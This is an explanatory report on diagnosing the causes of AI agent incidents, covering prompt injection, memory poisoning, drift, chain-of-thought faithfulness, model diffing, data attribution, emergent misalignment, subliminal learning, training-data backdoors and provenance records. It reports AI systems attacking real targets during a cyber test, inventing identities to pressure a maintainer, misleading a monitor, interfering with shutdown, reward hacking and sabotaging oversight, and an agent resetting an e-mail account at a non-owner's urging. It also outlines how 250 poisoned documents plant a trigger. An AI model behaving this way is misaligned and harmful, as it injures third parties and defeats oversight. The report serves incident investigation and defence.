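Replay and passage scores identify the text that led to an action, but not whether the text belonged there. The harness joins everything into one input, so an attacker's instruction and a harmless old note affect the model by the same route. Suppose the sentence "Query the supplier database directly for current prices" appears in different places, again with invented rates:

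| Where the sentence appears | Who wrote it | Direct queries in 100 runs | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier's page | The supplier | 62 | Compromise by prompt injection |
| Notes file | The agent, summarising its own work | 66 | Drift |
| Notes file | The agent, copying a supplier's page two weeks earlier | 66 | Compromise by memory poisoning |
| Manager's message | The manager | 70 | Authorised instruction |

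With 100 runs per row, chance could easily explain the differences in the rates. The two notes files are identical, so no test of the model could distinguish them. The diagnosis depends on who first wrote the sentence and whether that person had authority to direct the agent.

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) describes instruction hierarchies, in which developers train a model to give a system prompt precedence over a user's message or a tool result. If the training works, the rate for the supplier's page should be much lower than the rate for the manager's message. The paper also treats an injection as having more than one cause. The malicious page is part of the agent's circumstances, while a harness that fails to filter such pages is a flaw in the system, so finding an attacker doesn't rule out a fault.

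An agent's memory can change its behaviour without any attacker. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao and colleagues, 2025) studied agents that learn from records of their own work. A coding agent refused roughly half as many harmful requests after accumulating memories of past tasks. In another example, a customer-service agent whose records linked refunds to high ratings began to offer refunds that nobody had asked for. Records like these could lead to unwanted behaviour even if each one was accurate.

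Long contexts can have a similar effect within one run. In *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (2025), Arike and colleagues gave agents a goal, such as a rule for trading shares, and then exposed them to competing goals as the context grew. The best agent, based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, kept to its goal almost perfectly for more than 100,000 tokens (words or parts of words) in the hardest setting, but every model drifted to some extent.

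More recent replays suggest that a model's own latest steps can outweigh an instruction much sooner. In September 2026, Anthropic assessed incidents in which its models had attacked real systems during misconfigured cybersecurity tests. It replayed one transcript from points close to harmful actions, adding a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. Claude Mythos 5 stopped in 90 per cent of replays when the reminder was the last thing in the context, in 55 per cent when one turn of its own activity followed the reminder, and in 40 per cent when three turns did. The transcript already contained many steps towards the attack at those points, so the rates may not apply to a fresh run.

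*Alignment Drift in Long-Term Human–LLM Interaction* (Yao, 2026) proposes that, during a conversation, a model's inferences about the user stay in the context and shape its next inferences, until the current message matters less than the history. The account is conceptual, but an investigator could test it by replaying the conversation with the user's latest message but without the model's earlier replies, and checking whether the answer changes.

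Anthropic's Project Vend shows how hard it is to classify a case from a real deployment. In 2025, Anthropic let a Claude model run a small shop in its San Francisco office, managing its stock and prices. An article by the technology publisher O'Reilly presents the case as drift without an attacker, in which discounts increased and the agent accepted less plausible claims about authority and followed rules less closely. The article calls the shop simulated, although employees bought real goods.

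Anthropic reports that employees used chat messages to talk the agent into discounts. They were allowed to ask for a lower price but not to set one, so at least some of those discounts were closer to redirection by outsiders than to drift. Nobody gave the agent the same requests at the start and at the end, so it is unclear whether the agent became more generous or customers became more persistent once they saw that asking worked.

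### Agents redirected by people who were not their owners

In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues made authority an explicit part of their experiment. For two weeks in February 2026, twenty researchers interacted with agents that had e-mail, a chat server, a command line and lasting memory. Each agent had an owner, who controlled its machine and permissions, and everyone else was a non-owner.

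In the first case, a non-owner asked an agent to keep a secret. The agent agreed but later revealed that the secret existed. The non-owner then asked it to delete the e-mail containing the secret, but it had no tool for deleting e-mails. Under continued pressure, the agent suggested resetting the whole e-mail account, asked for confirmation, received it and did the reset. The agent lost access to its mail and had not reliably established that the secret was gone.

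The non-owner used ordinary conversation, so a filter for hidden instructions would have found nothing. The agent came up with the drastic solution itself, but this was still a compromise because the non-owner had no authority over the agent. The owner would need to know who sent each request and whether that person could authorise the loss of an e-mail account.

Shapira and colleagues found identity spoofing among other weaknesses, so a displayed name does not prove who sent a request. The agents in their study could also edit their own instruction files, which the harness sent to the model at every turn. A request from someone other than the owner could therefore end up in a file that looked like the owner's configuration. The study was not designed to estimate how often such failures occur, and its setup departed from the software's security recommendations, which advise against giving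 untrusted people direct access to an agent.

### Chain of thought as evidence of motive

A chain of thought, the reasoning text a model writes before it answers or acts, can save an investigator a lot of work. If the purchasing agent wrote "the supplier's page gives a query for current prices" before querying the database, that page would be the obvious first input to replay.

An investigator learns much less when the reasoning doesn't mention a possible influence. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Anthropic gave models the same questions with and without a hint at an answer. When a model switched to the hinted answer, probably because of the hint, the researchers checked whether its reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's did in 25 per cent of such cases and DeepSeek R1's in 39 per cent. If a model never mentions a hint it has not used, the lack of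 a mention in Claude's reasoning lowers the odds that the hint mattered by only a quarter (a likelihood ratio of 0.75/1).

A stated reason can also be wrong. In one of the incidents Anthropic assessed in September 2026, Mythos 5 was told in its prompt that it had no internet access. A configuration error gave it access to the real internet, where it published malicious software in a public repository. In its reasoning, the model repeatedly called its surroundings a simulation, and in July Anthropic had concluded from this that it attacked real targets because it believed they were part of the exercise.

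In the later investigation, Anthropic tested that explanation by replaying the run from just before the model committed to the plan, after adding signs that the system was real to the latest tool output. The share of continuations in which the model wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11 to 88 per cent, but the share in which it acted outside its test environment stayed at about 45 per cent. If the model's stated belief had caused the action, the second share should have fallen as the first rose.

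A more explicit edit did change the action. When Anthropic inserted a line stating that the host was live on the public internet, the model never uploaded the package by the original route, although in 22 per cent of runs it looked for a simulated way to upload it. The model could therefore respond to the fact that its target was real, but only when the text stated this unambiguously.

Other tests suggest that the context distorted how the model interpreted the evidence. Anthropic showed each tool result from the incident separately to fresh copies of Mythos 5, which judged 79 per cent of them likely to come from real systems. During the incident itself, the model had clearly drawn that conclusion after only 1 per cent of its actions. Anthropic now thinks it should not have made such strong claims about what the model believed based on the model's reasoning alone. The same reasoning misled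 one of Anthropic's automated monitors, which accepted that the environment was simulated and would have missed the incident.

An apparent motive can also come from unclear instructions. The research group Palisade found that some models interfered with a script that would shut them down before they finished a set of problems, and many readers took this as a sign of self-preservation. In *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025), Rajamanoharan and Nanda of Google DeepMind noticed that the models had been given competing instructions, to complete the problems and to allow the shutdown. When the researchers stated clearly that the shutdown took priority, the models they tested stopped interfering. A clearer instruction should be more likely to stop interference caused by a misunderstanding than interference caused by a drive for self-preservation. Palisade later reported that some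 models interfered even when explicitly told not to, so ambiguity does not explain every case.

Investigators may also have less usable reasoning in future. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra was harder to monitor. Separately, in 89 per cent of AISI's simulated runs, Astra correctly wrote that its tool results were fabricated. This makes the runs poor evidence of how the model would act when the results were real.

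### The AISI incident

UK AISI's *Incident Report* (August 2026) is one of the best-documented attempts to trace an agent's action to its cause. It lists 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet in 10 of 122 runs of a cybersecurity exercise. AISI had given the seven models open internet access and switched off the developers' filters against misuse. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project and invented identities to pressure the maintainer, who refused the code.

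AISI found no sign that an outsider had directed the first agent. But that agent left public messages with instructions for others working on the same exercise, and later agents found and used them. The instructions came from a party with no authority over the later agents, although that party was another agent pursuing the same task and not a human attacker. Replaying a later run without the messages would show how much they had contributed.

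AISI's misconfiguration of some tasks and the lack of any instruction to leave real people alone partly explain the behaviour. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about language models, found the attacks "entirely unsurprising" given the open internet access and the missing filters. But the effect differed greatly between models. Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of its 43 runs, while the other six models did so in one of 79, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Some of the affected agents also had the instructions they needed to solve the task as intended.

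AISI could not establish when the agent understood that it was acting in the real world, and the agent's reasoning gave mixed evidence. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports passages in which the agent wrote that GitHub, the site hosting the project, was "genuinely real", but seems to have concluded that the developers were part of the exercise.

Järviniemi and colleagues studied the question in October using a form of counterfactual replay. They summarized the agent's history up to just before the attack, added facts to the summary showing that the maintainer was a real person unrelated to the test, and let Mythos 5 continue for up to 50 turns. In separate copies, they asked the model directly whether the attack would harm anyone.

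After about four such edits, the model answered more often than not that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. Even with 16 edits, it continued the attack in every run the researchers observed. When they added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it continued in only 3 of 25 runs, though the true rate could be anywhere from about 4 to 30 per cent. The instruction therefore changed the model's behaviour far more than the facts about the maintainer did.

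Once it had the facts, the model could recognise the harm when asked directly. But the question itself raised the subject, so the answers don't show whether the model recognised the harm while it was attacking. In the runs where models attacked, only 11 to 57 per cent of transcripts, depending on the model, contained any reasoning about harm to real people or systems.

The justifications were often poor as well. Mythos 5 repeatedly inferred that the maintainer was an AI agent because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant. A human who uses such an assistant would have the same file, so the file's likelihood ratio is close to 1. Järviniemi and colleagues found clearly invalid arguments only for the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. They take this as evidence of motivated reasoning, probably in favour of finishing the task, but say they lack the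 information about training needed to confirm it.

A set of 100 simulated scenarios tested whether the behaviour was specific to one transcript. In each, the intended route had failed and an attack on an outside party was possible. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code in 60 per cent of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32 per cent and Claude Opus 4.8 in 8 per cent. The rates for Anthropic's newer models were 1 per cent or less. But those models also recognised much more often that they might be in a test, so the low rates may overstate their improvement.

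Anthropic made a similar comparison by replaying the same history with different models. From one point in the transcript, Mythos 5 began the attack in 83 per cent of replays, and three other models did so in 0 to 13 per cent, according to Kumari in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*. All four were given the same text, so the text alone cannot explain the difference. The other models may have been better at recognising a replay, or training may have given Mythos 5 a stronger tendency to continue.

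## Tracing behaviour to training or altered weights

Suppose the purchasing agent still queries the database directly in 58 of 100 runs after the investigator has replaced the suppliers' pages, emptied the notes file and reworded the system prompt. The approved model does so in 2 of 100 runs with the same inputs and harness. The difference must come from the new model's weights or from the way the provider runs them. The provider can check for a serving fault, like those that affected Claude in 2025, by running the same weights on other servers. If the rate stays at 58 per cent, the cause is probably in the weights.

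The weights can also be responsible when the action does depend on an input. These invented figures come from replays with a supplier's page that contains an odd phrase:

| Direct queries in 100 runs | Approved model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Page with the phrase | 3 | 61 |
| Page without the phrase | 2 | 4 |

The approved model read the same page and almost never queried the database, so something in the new model makes it react to the phrase. Replays of the new model alone would implicate only the page, because removing the phrase lowers the rate by 57 percentage points. The new model may follow instructions on web pages more readily than the approved model, or its training may have tied these exact words to the action. The investigator can test this by rewording the phrase, which should leave most of the effect intact unless it depends on the exact wording.

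### Dating the change

The investigator should first check that the agent is running the file the developer released, by comparing the file's cryptographic hash with the recorded one. A hash is a short fingerprint calculated from every byte of a file, so changing a single weight almost certainly changes it. If the hashes differ, someone altered or replaced the file, and the investigator should find out who had access to it. The reason may be harmless, since converting the weights to a more compact format also changes the hash. If the hashes match, the behaviour came from the developer's own training. A company that rents its model has to ask the provider to make this check.

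The developer can then date the change by testing checkpoints, the copies of the weights that it saved during training. If the behaviour appeared once and stayed, each test of the middle remaining checkpoint halves the search, so six tests can narrow 64 intervals to one. Some changes have no clear starting point. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, trained models on narrow sets of bad advice, such as risky financial tips. In most cases, harmful answers to unrelated questions became steadily more common as the models' error on the training data fell.

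Once the developer has found the interval, it can look at what the model was trained on then. Xiao and Aranguri (2026), in *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, did this for OLMo 2, whose training data and checkpoints are public. The finished model sometimes complied with a harmful request if the user added a harmless formatting instruction, such as a limit of 50 words. On 120 prompts of this kind, it gave harmful responses 7.63 per cent of the time. An earlier checkpoint almost never complied, with or without the added instruction.

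Between the two checkpoints, the developer trained the model on 378,341 pairs of responses, making the preferred response in each pair more likely and the rejected one less likely. The fault therefore arose in that stage, but there are too many pairs for people to read carefully.

### Comparing activations before and after training

Model diffing compares the internal workings of two versions of a model. As a model reads text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) compare the activations in four steps:

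1. They run both versions on 10,000 unrelated web texts and record the activations in a middle layer for the first five tokens.
2. They subtract the old version's activations from the new version's and average the differences.
3. They translate the average difference into the words the model associates with it.
4. They add an enlarged copy of the difference to the new version's activations while it answers ordinary questions, which exaggerates the effect of the training.

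For a model trained on risky financial advice, the third step produced words such as "stocks" and "investments". In the fourth step, the model began recommending high-growth stocks when asked for something unrelated.

Minder and colleagues tested the method on 33 models that had been fine-tuned, or trained further on a smaller dataset. They gave an AI agent the diffing results and let it put five questions to both the original and fine-tuned versions. The agent identified the general purpose of the training for 91 per cent of the models. An agent that could ask 50 questions but had no diffing results did so for 39 per cent.

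Training left unusually readable traces in these models because the data was so uniform. When Minder and colleagues mixed in an equal amount of ordinary text, no agent's average score was higher than the grade for naming the general topic. The broad training that turns a model into a chat assistant left little or no readable trace. This method might therefore miss a fault like OLMo 2's, which came from a large and varied dataset, and an attacker could weaken the evidence by mixing in ordinary text.

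Other methods look for the particular concepts that changed. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations down into features, only a few of which are active at once. Many features correspond to a recognisable concept. The researchers measured 2.1 million features in GPT-4o before and after training it on bad advice, and selected 1,000 whose activity had risen. They then artificially strengthened each one and kept the ten that most affected the model's behaviour.

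The most powerful was a "toxic persona" feature. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o give malicious answers, and weakening it suppressed such answers in the retrained models. This is better evidence than a rise in the feature's activity alone, because it tests what happens when only the feature changes.

A crosscoder is a similar network that learns one set of features for both versions. Each feature *i* has a direction in the old version, *d*ᵢ(old), and one in the new version, *d*ᵢ(new). Comparing their lengths indicates where the feature belongs:

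*R*ᵢ = |*d*ᵢ(old)| / ( |*d*ᵢ(old)| + |*d*ᵢ(new)| )

A value near 0.5 means that both versions use the feature, and a value near 0 suggests that it is new. However, *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (2025) describes how a crosscoder can mark a shared concept as new if the old version represents it with a different combination of features. Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026) explain in *Delta-Crosscoder* that ordinary crosscoders also overlook the small changes left by narrow training, because those changes contribute little to the error that crosscoders are trained to reduce.

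Kassem and colleagues added a term that rewards the crosscoder for predicting the difference between the versions. In tests on ten models, they used it to find features that changed the trained behaviour when strengthened or weakened. They also applied these features to the original models. If strengthening a feature in the original model produces the same behaviour, the model probably already had the ability and training only made it more likely to appear.

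### Following a trait through training

A developer who already suspects a particular trait, such as flattery, can follow it from checkpoint to checkpoint. Chen, Arditi and colleagues introduced persona vectors for this kind of monitoring in 2025. The book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that the procedure needs only a description of the trait in ordinary language. Software writes some prompts that bring the trait out and others that suppress it, and the vector is the difference between the average activations:

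*v* = (average with the trait) − (average without the trait)

For a checkpoint with average activations *a*ₜ on a fixed set of prompts, the developer can calculate

score(*t*) = *a*ₜ · *v* / |*v*|

which measures how far the activations lie in the direction of the trait. If the score for flattery jumps between two checkpoints, the data used between them deserves a closer look. The same calculation works for training examples. According to Xiao and Aranguri, Chen and colleagues found that the examples' positions along these vectors correlated strongly with the changes in behaviour after training.

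A model may acquire a trait before the trait shows in its behaviour. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) found that vectors taken from early in pretraining, the first and longest stage of training on general text, could still steer the finished model. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) searched a million web documents for the origins of features linked to harmful behaviour and repeatedly found stories about villains and domination. If the purchasing agent became reckless after fine-tuning, the fine-tuning data may have strengthened a tendency that the model had learned from fiction.

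Persona vectors can only reveal traits that someone has thought to define, and OLMo 2's weakness for formatting instructions probably wouldn't have been one of them. A vector may also not work for models trained on different data. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) extracted directions for harmful behaviour from models trained on differently formatted datasets and found that they had little in common and sometimes pointed in opposite directions. A sudden change in the score is therefore a reason to test how the checkpoints before and after it behave, but it can't replace those tests.

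### Finding the responsible training examples

The most direct way to measure a training example's effect is to train the model again without it. *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025) explains that this usually takes too much computation, since every example needs its own training run. Influence functions estimate the result from the finished model instead. For a training example *z* and a suspicious answer *q*,

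influence(*z*, *q*) = −∇*L*(*q*)ᵀ *H*⁻¹ ∇*L*(*z*)

Here *L* is the model's error, and its gradient ∇*L* is the direction in which a small change to the weights would increase that error fastest. *H* describes how the gradients change with the weights. If the influence is negative, counting *z* more heavily in training would reduce the error on *q*, making the suspicious answer more likely.

The formula is an approximation for small changes, and language models are too large for *H* to be calculated exactly. *Under the Influence* (2026) found that the highest-ranked examples were relevant on average but did not always have the property being investigated. For the purchasing agent, the top example might be a document about suppliers that doesn't show anyone bypassing an approved source. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites evidence that the estimates can match only weakly what happens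 when researchers remove or reweight the examples.

Researchers can also rank training examples by their influence on a concept instead of a single answer. *Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and Jaburi, 2026) measured each example's influence on an internal direction that represents a behaviour. The method performed about as well as ordinary influence functions and was easier to apply to large datasets.

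Retraining can confirm whether a ranking is right. For each pair of responses in OLMo 2's data, Xiao and Aranguri calculated how the activations differed between the preferred and the rejected response. They ranked the pairs by how closely this difference matched the one between harmful answers and refusals. They then changed the data and repeated the whole training stage:

| Change to the training data | Harmful responses |
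|---|---|
| None | 7.63 per cent |
| Remove 30,000 random pairs | 6.67 per cent |
| Remove the 30,000 highest-ranked pairs | 2.86 per cent |
| Swap preferred and rejected responses in 30,000 random pairs | 4.96 per cent |
| Swap them in the 30,000 highest-ranked pairs | 1.66 per cent |

The random changes serve as a control. Swapping random pairs also reduced the harmful responses, so the ranking can't account for all of the drop to 1.66 per cent. Removing 12,000 random pairs raised the rate to 8.18 per cent, which suggests that the rate varies by about a percentage point for reasons unrelated to the fault. The fall to 2.86 per cent is much larger than that.

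The fault was visible in the highest-ranked pairs, many of which contained a harmful request, a preferred response that complied and a rejected response that refused. An automated grader had chosen the preferred responses from the outputs of 20 models, and nobody had deliberately added harmful examples.

The best ranking method depended on how much data the researchers removed. When they removed 3,000 pairs, a gradient-based method did better than the activation ranking (3.75 against 5.13 per cent), but with 30,000 it did worse (5.78 against 2.86). This fits the warning in *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) that a single type of method may give an incomplete picture. Xiao and Aranguri also tested only one fault in one family of models.

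### Emergent misalignment

Even if a developer finds the training examples that caused a behaviour, the examples may not resemble it. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests answered with insecure code. According to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026), the model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. It suggested violence as a way to make quick money and argued for eradicating humanity. This effect is called emergent misalignment.

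Wang and colleagues reproduced the effect and also found it after training on incorrect advice in eight fields, including health, car maintenance and mathematics. Training on correct advice in the same fields did not cause it. Subtly wrong answers had a slightly stronger effect than obviously wrong ones, so a quick look through the data might miss the worst examples. Reinforcement learning also produced the effect when the grader rewarded wrong answers, even though the model never saw an example written by someone else.

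The problem can also arise in conditions closer to ordinary development, through reward hacking, in which a model learns to game the measure that scores it. Domingues and colleagues cite work published by MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic in November 2025, in which reward hacking in production reinforcement learning led to emergent misalignment. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found a narrower effect. Their model learned to hack rewards on real coding tasks and then deceived people and sabotaged oversight more often, but it did not become broadly misaligned. How far reward hacking leads to other misbehaviour therefore seems to depend on the training setup.

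Other researchers have reproduced the basic effect. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) trained Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial advice, and the share of misaligned answers rose from 0 to 40.7 per cent. The size of the effect varies greatly with details that seem unimportant. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* found that changing only the format of the training prompts weakened the effect by 52.5 per cent on average. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) found that misalignment spread more readily to the same kind of task on a new topic than to a new kind of task on a similar topic. An agent trained on bad purchasing advice might therefore be more likely to give bad travel advice than to write a misleading purchasing report.

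Training on good examples may not correct misalignment as easily as it first appeared to. Wang and colleagues reported that 200 harmless examples fully suppressed the misalignment caused by insecure code. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) also saw what looked like a rapid recovery, but most of it disappeared once they controlled for response length. They also found that abrupt changes inside the model did not consistently coincide with changes in its behaviour.

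It is less clear whether harmless data can cause the effect. *Position* (2026), a paper calling for stronger evidence in misalignment research, trained models on unusual aesthetic preferences and on toilet humour. Of the coherent answers, 5.88 and 4.52 per cent respectively were misaligned, compared with 4.01 per cent in an earlier study that used insecure code. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues trained models on answers from a chemistry forum. Even the answers with the most votes caused some misalignment, although the most downvoted ones caused more.

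Domingues and colleagues ran a stricter comparison with eight models and 13 datasets known to cause misalignment. For 12 of the datasets, they also trained models on the same prompts with good answers, and these models showed almost no change. The results are compatible if the effect depends on how far the data departs from the answers the model would normally give. Unusual tastes and forum posts may differ from those answers without being harmful.

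Domingues and colleagues also found that models with nearly the same overall rate of misalignment could misbehave in very different ways. One might deceive users more often while another produced more abuse. An investigator who compares only the overall rate with published results could therefore attribute the behaviour to the wrong kind of training data. The rate also changes with the test questions, the model that judges the answers and the threshold for calling an answer misaligned.

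### Subliminal learning

A trait can pass from one model to another through data that has no visible connection with it. In their 2025 experiments, Cloud and colleagues told a "teacher" model to love cats and had it continue sequences of random numbers. They removed every output that contained anything except numbers and trained a "student" model on the rest. When asked for its favourite animal, the student chose cats more often than it had before this training. They called this effect subliminal learning.

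*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with two small open models. LoRA is a form of fine-tuning that leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones. The effect was strongest when this set was medium-sized, and it disappeared when the researchers trained all the weights.

The students' preference also depended heavily on the system prompt. In one test, the teacher model had a preference for wolves, and the student models were trained with a system prompt that called them ChatGPT. When tested with that prompt, the students mentioned wolves in up to 97.9 per cent of their answers. With the model's usual prompt, they mentioned wolves in only 0.9 per cent. An investigator who replayed such a case would find that the system prompt controlled the behaviour, although the preference came from the training data.

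Nief and colleagues conclude that subliminal learning is fragile and an unreliable way to transmit behaviour. *Beyond Owls* (2026) also finds the effect sensitive to the setup, but reports that it can transmit more than simple preferences. The student models in its experiments became better at counting letters and acquired a backdoor and a tendency to hack in an agent task. These results show that such transfer is possible, but not how often it happens in ordinary development. A developer therefore can't rule out training data as the source of a trait just by reading it, however carefully, and also needs to know which model produced it.

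### Deliberate poisoning

An attacker can also change a model's behaviour by poisoning its training data, often to plant a backdoor. In 2025, researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute tested the usual assumption that the attacker must control a certain percentage of the data, which would make large models harder to poison.

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to the training data. Each one contained ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then gibberish. A successful attack would make the model write gibberish after the trigger and behave normally otherwise.

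The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but succeeded with 250 at every model size, although the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. For the 13-billion-parameter models, 250 documents made up 0.00016 per cent of the training text. Souly and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B to comply with harmful requests after a trigger. The number of poisoned examples again mattered more than their share, and increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to the attack's success.

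Writing gibberish is simple to learn, and a more complex behaviour might require more documents. Souly and colleagues did not test whether the backdoors from pretraining would survive the later training that makes a model safe and useful. In a related test, where the trigger changed the language of the answer, further training on clean data gradually weakened the backdoor. The experiments therefore don't show that 250 web pages could compromise a finished commercial model.

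A backdoor that depends on many documents poses a problem for training-data attribution, similar to the one that duplicate passages cause in replays. If 250 documents create a backdoor and 100 do not, removing any one of the 250 would probably change nothing. A developer would have to identify the documents as a group, perhaps by their shared phrase or source, and retrain without all of them.

Detecting a backdoor without knowing its trigger remains difficult in 2026. Some methods search the weights for signs of a trigger, while others compare activations before and after training. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) and *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) both compare activations, though the second paper uses a model with only 360 million parameters. Researchers usually test detectors on backdoors they planted themselves, often in small models. A positive result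 can give an investigator something specific to test, but a negative result doesn't rule out a backdoor, and some models can contain backdoors that are undetectable even in theory.

### Why intent has to come from the records

Misbehaviour that appears only in response to a trigger is weak evidence of an attacker. OLMo 2 behaved as if it had a backdoor activated by formatting instructions, but the cause was an automated grader's mistakes. Attempts to repair a model can also leave it misbehaving only in some situations. Domingues and colleagues cite work in which, after some treatments for emergent misalignment, models passed the standard tests but still misbehaved in particular contexts.

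The content of the training data can also mislead investigators. The harmful examples in OLMo 2's data looked like sabotage but were accidental. An attacker could also use a teacher model to produce harmless-looking numbers that pass an unwanted trait to a model trained on them. Deliberate poisoning and accidental contamination can therefore affect a model in similar ways, so to determine intent, the investigator has to examine the history of the data and of access to the training system.

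Suppose the purchasing agent's developer traces the direct queries to 250 documents that pair an odd phrase with database commands. If poisoning and a faulty data source were equally likely to produce such a pattern, the likelihood ratio would be 1, and a prior probability of 5 per cent for poisoning would stay at 5 per cent. The developer then finds that one account uploaded all 250 documents in the week before the data was collected. If the probability of that were 0.6 under poisoning and 0.01 under an accident, the likelihood ratio would be 60, and the probability of poisoning would rise to about 76 per cent.

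An innocent origin for the training documents would make compromise less likely. For example, they might be copies of a software manual that hundreds of websites had hosted for years, or the output of the developer's own data generator after a faulty update. For a weights file whose hash has changed, the equivalent evidence is a record of which accounts could write to it and when they did.

Access logs are less useful against someone whose job includes changing the data. If a contractor slipped the 250 documents into a routine delivery, the log would contain an authorised upload at the usual time. The developer would need evidence from outside the training system, such as the contractor's drafts or a payment from a supplier who benefited from the queries.

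## What provenance records must contain

The diagnoses described so far depend on information stored before the incident. Replay requires the exact text the model received, comparing versions requires the old version, and finding the author of an instruction requires a history of who wrote what. A provenance record documents where an agent, input or action came from and what it was derived from. The company that runs the purchasing agent can't predict which incident it will face, but it can list the questions an investigator would ask and store the records needed to answer them.

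### From questions to records

After the direct database query, an investigator would ask which version of the agent was running and what had changed since the company approved it. They would also ask what the agent had read, who wrote it and whether that person could give the agent instructions. They would check which permission allowed the query and whether any earlier attempts had failed. They would also look for the agent's written reasoning, the settings needed for a replay and any approval by a person.

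| Record | Causes it helps to separate | What the company loses without it |
|---|---|---|
| Identity and hashes of the model, system prompt, tools and memory | A replaced or edited part, or different behaviour from the same parts | Nobody can establish which version acted or rebuild it for comparison |
| Training and update history | An authorised update, or poisoned data and altered weights | A change in the weights has no date and no author |
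| Each input, with its source and the source's authority | Compromise, drift through the agent's own notes, or a legitimate instruction | Replay can find the responsible sentence but not whether its author had any authority |
| Each action, with the permission that allowed it | A permission granted by mistake, or a misused login | Nobody can tell whether the agent exceeded its permissions |
| Refused attempts | A new ability or tendency, or an old tendency that a wider permission released | A long-standing habit looks new on the day someone widens the permissions |
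| The agent's reasoning | A misread instruction or a planted one, if replay confirms the agent's account | The investigator has to test many more inputs |
| Sampling settings and saved state | A rare chance event, or a regular response to the same situation | Nobody can repeat the decision under the same conditions |
| Human approvals | An authorised shortcut, or drift and compromise | A manager's forgotten "yes" looks like the agent's own initiative |

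An agent needs several kinds of identity record. Otsuka and colleagues distinguish the trained model, the configured agent, the running process and the authority that a person has delegated. One hash can identify the model's weights and another the system prompt. A short-lived certificate can identify the process, and an access token can link the agent to the person it works for. Thousands of copies of an agent may run at once with the same weights and prompt, so only the certificate identifies the copy that sent a particular query.

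Otsuka and colleagues cite a finding that only 21.9 per cent of organisations treat agents as separate identities, while 45.6 per cent run them on shared API keys, which are passwords for software. Others let agents use an employee's login. *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime* (Oswal and Cadeddu, 2026) points out that every later log then records the agent's actions as the employee's. Oswal and Cadeddu's company sells software for controlling agents, and their paper describes a design without measuring how well it works.

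Provenance records must include refused attempts, which are easy to overlook because they change nothing. Suppose an administrator gives the purchasing agent access to the supplier database on 1 June, and the agent completes no direct queries in May and twelve in June. If the database refused eleven attempts in May, the agent's tendency to query it hardly changed, and the new permission explains the difference. Without a record of those refusals, the increase would look like a new ability or sudden drift.

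Oswal and Cadeddu's system blocks any action that no policy permits and records the attempt. It stores the names of the action's parameters but not their values, because nobody has yet decided which values are sensitive. It also keeps one row per type of action instead of one per attempt, since a blocked agent may retry until it fills the table. For diagnosis, each row would need a daily count, because otherwise eleven attempts in May would look the same as one.

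In 2025, researchers reported EchoLeak, a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let an attacker extract confidential data by sending an e-mail with hidden instructions. Ezell and colleagues tried to analyse it from public information. They could identify the malicious e-mail and the failure to filter it, but could not tell whether the model had mistaken the hidden text for a trusted request or had recognised it as malicious and complied anyway. To find out, an investigator would need the activity logs and the model's reasoning. Judging Microsoft's repair would also require the history of changes to Copilot's defences.

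### The W3C PROV model

A list of records does not show how they are connected. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets standards for the web, published a general model for such connections in 2013. W3C's *PROV-DM* (2013) has three basic types:

- An entity is a thing with some fixed aspects, such as a file or a web page.
- An activity happens over a period of time and uses or produces entities.
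- An agent bears some responsibility for an activity, an entity or another agent's activity. It can be a person, an organisation or a piece of software, so the term is much broader than "AI agent".

Seven core relations connect these types. In the purchasing agent's case, part of the graph might look like this:

| From | Relation | To |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier's page, copy from Monday 06:02 (entity) | was attributed to | Supplier (agent) |
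| Model call 7 (activity) | used | Supplier's page |
| Model call 7 | used | System prompt (entity) |
| Model call 7 | was associated with | Purchasing agent (agent) |
| Query script (entity) | was generated by | Model call 7 |
| Query script | was derived from | Supplier's page |
| Database query (activity) | used | Query script |
| Database query | used | Reporting login (entity) |
| Price list (entity) | was generated by | Database query |
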